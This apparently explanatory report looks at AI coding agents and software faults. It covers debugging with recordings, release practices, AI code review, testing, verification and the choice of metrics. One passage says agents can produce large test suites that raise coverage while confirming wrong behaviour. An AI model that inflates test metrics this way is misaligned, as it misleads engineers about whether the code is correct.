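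Following a program step by step is difficult even for a model that rarely makes mistakes. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, calculate that a model that follows each step correctly 98% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting through 50 steps without an error (0.98⁵⁰). A failed test often gives the model little information about where the fault is. If the fault is equally likely to be on any of 32 lines, finding it takes five yes-or-no answers, each halving the number of candidates, and knowing only that a test failed provides at most one of them.

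Recording slows the program down and takes up storage, and a recording of a payment system may contain customers' private data. The recorder must also be running when the fault occurs, so a company that starts recording after an outage can't capture the fault until it happens again.

### Undo's experiments on GDB

Barisione tested two coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-5 Codex. When the agents had a recording, they got only a short question about why GDB had crashed. Without a recording, they either were allowed to change, compile and run GDB, or had to explain the crash from the source code and the exact commands that caused it.

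| What the agent had | Claude Code: correct on the first attempt | Codex CLI: correct on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A recording | 100% | 100% |
| Permission to change and run GDB | 0% | 0% |
| Source code and the crash commands | 20% | 25% |

Claude Code reached the correct diagnosis from the recording for $1.21. With GDB but no recording, it needed four attempts and several hints to reach the right explanation, at a cost of $7.96.

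These results concern a single bug of a type that suits the product, and an employee of the seller ran the tests. Barisione doesn't say how many runs each percentage is based on, but at least one of the zeros came from a single run. An agent that could diagnose half of all such bugs would fail a single run half the time. In the run behind that zero, Codex CLI could use GDB and took almost an hour, and Barisione chose not to repeat it. Barisione called Codex's first answer "almost-correct", whereas Undo's *AI Can Debug Complex Systems*, a shorter version for potential customers, calls it incorrect.

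Undo also advertises that agents with its recordings cost between 1/4 and 1/58 as much as agents without them. The 1/58 comes from the same Codex run, which Barisione admits was particularly bad. The gap is much smaller for the cheapest alternative, which is to work from source code alone. A wrong answer that way cost $0.39, and Claude Code was right a fifth of the time, so a correct answer would cost roughly $1.95. The recording is still cheaper, and the engineer doesn't have to pick out the right answer from several wrong ones. The source-only agents also had the crash commands, which a customer's bug report might not include.

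### Other tests of runtime context

Hackett (*Web Debug Bench*) reports a larger test by Replay, which sells recordings of web applications. Four research teams that don't sell recordings have tested other kinds of runtime information. Sun, Yang and colleagues (*DebugHarness*, 2026) gave an agent the debugger GDB, a replay tool called rr and a tool for inspecting memory. Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (*Pdb or Not to Be*, 2026) replaced an agent's command line with a live debugger, which can't go backwards. Adnan and Kuhn wrote the values of variables from a failed test next to the lines of code that produced them. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (*Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, 2026) let agents run and step through short programs with planted faults.

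| Test | Runtime information | Success with it | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackett: 177 hard bugs in web applications | Recording | 76% | 61% |
| Sun and colleagues: 200 security bugs in C and C++ | Debugger, replay and memory tools | 89.5% | 77% |
| Magnuson and colleagues: 500 Python issues, two models | Live debugger instead of a command line | 49.6% and 40.3% | 56.7% for both |
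| Adnan and Kuhn: 1,014 tasks that repeated repairs had failed to solve | Variables' values from one failed test | 29.5% | 22.4% |
| Daxerer and colleagues: short Python programs, three models | Debugger and the ability to run code | 98.8% to 99.9% | 96.7% to 99.9% |

Hackett's 15-point gain would have been about 6 points if Replay had kept the 255 easier problems that every agent solved. Claude Code would then have solved about 90% of the problems with recordings and 84% without. Codex scored 68% on the hard problems without recordings, so switching from Claude Code to Codex gained about half as much as adding recordings. An agent using Replay's product also wrote the answer key, which could favour the kind of explanations the product tends to produce.

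Sun and colleagues' test is closest to the work of Undo's customers, many of whom have large C and C++ programs. With GDB alone, the agent repaired 82% of the bugs, so replay and the memory tool together added 7.5 percentage points. The researchers removed both at once, so replay could account for anywhere from none to all of that gain. Without the two tools, the success rate on use-after-free bugs, the type that crashed GDB, fell from 86.7% to 70.6%. The agent spent 11% of its time using the debugging tools.

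The tools sometimes did harm. Five of the bugs were fixed only by the agent without a debugger, mostly because the compiler had rearranged the program to make it faster, so the debugger's information no longer matched the source code. The test supplied inputs that reliably triggered each crash, so it doesn't show how much a recording helps with faults that are hard to reproduce, where Undo expects the largest benefit.

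Live debuggers' poor results are probably due largely to how agents use them. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that each debugger command requires another call to the model but returns little information. In one example, an agent exchanged 29 messages with a debugger without making clear progress. The paper's tool instead summarizes a whole function call, including its inputs, the lines it ran, the values they changed and the result. Adding it to two existing agents raised the number of tasks they solved by 6.2% to 18.5%.

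However, more information isn't always better. In Adnan and Kuhn's experiment, values from one failed test led to 299 repairs, while values from every failed test led to 261. On a set of algorithm puzzles, the recorded values didn't help, and fresh attempts solved slightly more. These were small models from 2024, which may handle long inputs less well than current ones.

An incomplete recording can also mislead an agent. In *LLM as an Execution Estimator* (2025), a time travel debugging agent succeeded on 73% of real bugs, and on 89% after an AI model filled in data missing from the recording.

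The most recent models need the least help on easy problems. In Daxerer and colleagues' test, Sol 6.1 found 99.9% of the faults from source code alone, and the debugger didn't improve on that. Luna 6 gained 2.1 percentage points with the debugger, but agents encouraged to use it consumed about 15 to 27 times as many tokens. When the agents could choose, they mostly ran small test scripts instead of stepping through the program, and kept most of the benefit. Unlike a 30-year-old trading platform, though, most of these programs had fewer than 20 lines before the researchers rewrote them, and came with an exact description of what they should do.

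Together, the tests support Undo's argument for memory bugs and other bugs whose cause occurs long before the crash. They don't support a jump from 0% to 100% on hard bugs in general. Runtime context also can't supply a missing requirement. A recording of the shop's program would show how it discounted each item, but not that the shop wanted to discount whole orders.

Companies can try the approach without buying Undo's product. The replay tool used in Sun and colleagues' test, rr, is free, and a published package called *rr-mcp* lets AI agents use it.

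### Limiting the damage from each change

Other remedies work whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty code. The simplest is to release fewer changes at a time. The continuous delivery chapter of Google's book on software engineering argues that "faster is safer" because smaller batches lead to higher quality over time.

Suppose a release contains 16 changes and one of them breaks the service. Engineers who test half the remaining changes at a time need four rounds to find the faulty one. If they reverse the whole release, customers also lose 15 good changes. Releasing each change separately avoids both problems, although it doesn't make any change less likely to fail. This requires 16 releases instead of one, which is practical only if building, testing and releasing are largely automatic. Agents also tend to work against small releases by making changes larger, since pull requests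 in Faros AI's data grew in size by half as teams used more AI.

A staged release gives a change to a few users first. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Shipping to Production* describes how Facebook moves new code through four environments: an automated test system, the company's own employees, one smaller region, and finally all users. If the measurements look wrong at any stage, the release stops automatically.

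Staged release works best for companies with a huge number of users. According to ByteByteGo's *How Spotify Ships to 675 Million Users Every Week Without Breaking Things*, Spotify sends a new version of its app to 1% of users first. With 777 million monthly users, that is nearly 8 million people, so a fault that affects one user in 100,000 would appear about 78 times. A trading platform with 5,000 clients would try the change on 50 of them and almost certainly miss such a fault.

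Spotify also uses feature flags, which are switches that turn part of a program on or off without a new release. If a new feature causes problems, engineers can switch it off in moments and look for the root cause later. However, they have to keep track of hundreds of flags, each of which may have different settings for different countries. Switching off a feature also can't undo harm already done, such as lost payments.

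After several incidents, engineers at Akamai, which runs a large part of the internet's delivery infrastructure, reworked how they make changes. They argue in ACM Queue that better controls like these require investment at first but can make a company faster overall.

### Spotify's response to twice as many changes

InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to a sharp increase in code changes from agents by altering how it tests code, monitors live systems, prioritises workloads and automates maintenance, as well as its ability to reverse changes.

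Singer, Spotify's head of technology, wrote in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* in September that "AI slop" wasn't among the main problems, and that the pace of change had forced the company to adapt. This fits the evidence that failures can increase simply because there are more changes. Spotify runs nearly 3,000 interdependent services, so a fault in one can quickly affect others.

Singer's account is a useful description of what one company chose to do, but it can't show which changes worked, because Spotify made several. The company also sells some of its internal tools, so it benefits from a reputation for good engineering. In July, Spotify published a report on two months of reliability problems for podcast creators. These problems alone don't show that its controls were failing, or that AI was responsible.

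Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that an automated system has merged more than 2.5 million routine maintenance changes, most of them after automatic checks instead of human review. Spotify built the system before it had agents, because its code was growing seven times faster than its number of engineers. Automatic merging suits tasks like updating the same library in a thousand programs, since each program's tests can confirm that it still works, but it is a poor fit for a new discount rule, because the tests may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

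Some changes work as intended but still make the product worse. Spotify's *When AI writes the code, who decides what ships?*, which promotes the company's experimentation tool, reports that Spotify reverses 42% of the experiments it runs with that tool. These changes still took time to write and review, and a company that counts merged changes will overestimate what its agents have achieved.

### DORA's seven capabilities

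DORA's 2025 research identified seven capabilities that go together with better results from AI:

- a clear policy on AI that employees know about
- well-organised and reliable internal data
- AI tools that can use this internal data
- strong version control, which saves every earlier version of the code
- small batches of work
- a focus on what users need
- a good internal platform, meaning shared tools for building, testing and releasing software

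Strong version control and small batches are the most relevant to failures because they make a bad change easier to find and undo. DORA found that AI use was more strongly linked to team performance among people who often used version control to reverse changes. In *AI is an Amplifier*, Harvey (2026) argues from this research that AI magnifies what an organisation already does well or badly. On this view, a team with slow, unreliable tests should fix them before it buys more agents.

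The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it has the same weakness as DORA's other results. Well-run organisations probably do better for many reasons, so a struggling company that copied all seven capabilities might gain less than DORA's comparisons suggest.

### Review by a second AI model

Agents can review far more code than people can, and a different model may notice mistakes that the model writing the code missed. *VS Code 1.135 Gives AI Coding Agents a Second Opinion* (Smith, 2026) describes Rubber Duck, an experimental feature that Microsoft added to its code editor in August. When the developer types a command, another model checks the agent's plan, code and tests for gaps.

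How well this works depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of faults independently, 4% will get past both, but nearly 20% could get through if they tend to miss the same ones. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of software researchers, recommends using different models to write code and to attack it, so that the whole industry doesn't share one model's blind spots. Smith doesn't report how many faults Rubber Duck catches.

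*SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents find and fix bugs in real web applications, using 200 tasks. The best of 15 agents passed 59% of the tasks, and nine passed fewer than half. When five of the agents were given a detailed description of the bug, each passed about 96%, so most of their failures must have come from not finding the bugs. A clear bug report from a tester or a customer therefore still helps an agent a lot.

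False alarms are another drawback of AI review. Suppose 37 of 1,000 changes are faulty, about the rate for agents' pull requests in the 2025 comparison, and an AI reviewer flags 60% of the faulty changes and 10% of the good ones. It would raise about 118 alarms, of which 22 would be real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, engineers would spend just under an hour for each fault caught. That is well worth the time for a payment system, but perhaps not for a prototype. Engineers who see four false alarms for every real one may also stop reading them carefully.

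### Stronger tests and formal verification

Agents can write tests as quickly as they write code, but more tests don't always find more faults. Companies often measure tests by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Burns and colleagues warn that agents can produce large test suites that raise coverage while confirming the wrong behaviour. For example, a test that accepted the shop's faulty discount would still count towards coverage.

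A property-based test checks a rule that should always hold against many automatically generated inputs. For the shop, the rule could be that two orders with the same total price before the discount must cost the same after it. An $80 item would cost $72 under the agent's code, while the $50 and $30 items together would cost $75, so the test would fail. The engineer doesn't have to think of this order, but somebody still has to know that the discount applies to the whole order.

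Formal verification proves mathematically that a program obeys a precise specification for every possible input. For the bank, the specification might require that the balance include both payments after any two are made. A proof would have to cover payments that arrive at the same instant.

Writing such specifications is slow and expensive, and the methods are hard to apply to large programs. Burns and colleagues want AI models to write the code and the formal specification together, with an automatic checker that sends any failure back to the model. This could make verification much cheaper. But if the model misunderstands the shop's request, it may write the wrong rule into both, and the program will then pass the check and still give customers the wrong discount. They therefore also want models that ask users about unclear requirements before writing anything. Their proposals rest on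 expert judgement rather than a comparison of how many defects each method prevents.

For now, companies with mission-critical software will probably benefit most from verifying small, stable parts where mistakes would do serious damage, such as the code that updates balances. For most of the rest, they can use property-based tests, which take less work.

### Choosing what to measure

Undo's report recommends judging AI by defect rates and mean time to resolution instead of lines of code. Lines of code are a particularly bad measure for agents, which can produce them almost without limit.

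Defect rates are closer to what customers care about, but they depend on how a team counts changes. If 5 of 100 changes cause a fault, the rate is 5%. If the team splits each change in two and still has five faulty ones, the rate falls to 2.5%. Smaller changes have real benefits, but in this case customers see just as many faults. A team can also appear to get worse because better monitoring finds faults the team used to miss.

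Mean time to resolution can rise when a company improves. If a team has eight short incidents and two long ones in a quarter, and then introduces better tests that prevent all the short ones, only the long ones remain in the average.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents lasting 30 minutes | 8 | 0 |
| Incidents lasting 6 hours | 2 | 2 |
| Mean time to resolution | 1.6 hours | 6 hours |
| Total downtime | 16 hours | 12 hours |

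The mean nearly quadruples, although customers lose four fewer hours. The mean can also fall while customers lose more hours, if agents cause many small incidents that engineers quickly reverse. A fast reversal can also end the measured time before anybody has found the root cause, and the same fault may come back a month later.

A company can avoid most of these traps by tracking the number of incidents, the total time customers were affected, and how often the same root cause recurs. For systems that handle money or private data, it should also measure the harm, since a five-minute fault that sends payments to the wrong accounts can be worse than a day offline.

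The same approach could show whether recordings are worth buying. A company could record every failure in its test systems for a few months, then let engineers and their agents open the recordings for a randomly chosen half of the failures. It would compare the two halves on how long it took to find the root cause and how often the fault came back after the repair. Most companies have enough failing tests to run this trial without waiting for an outage.
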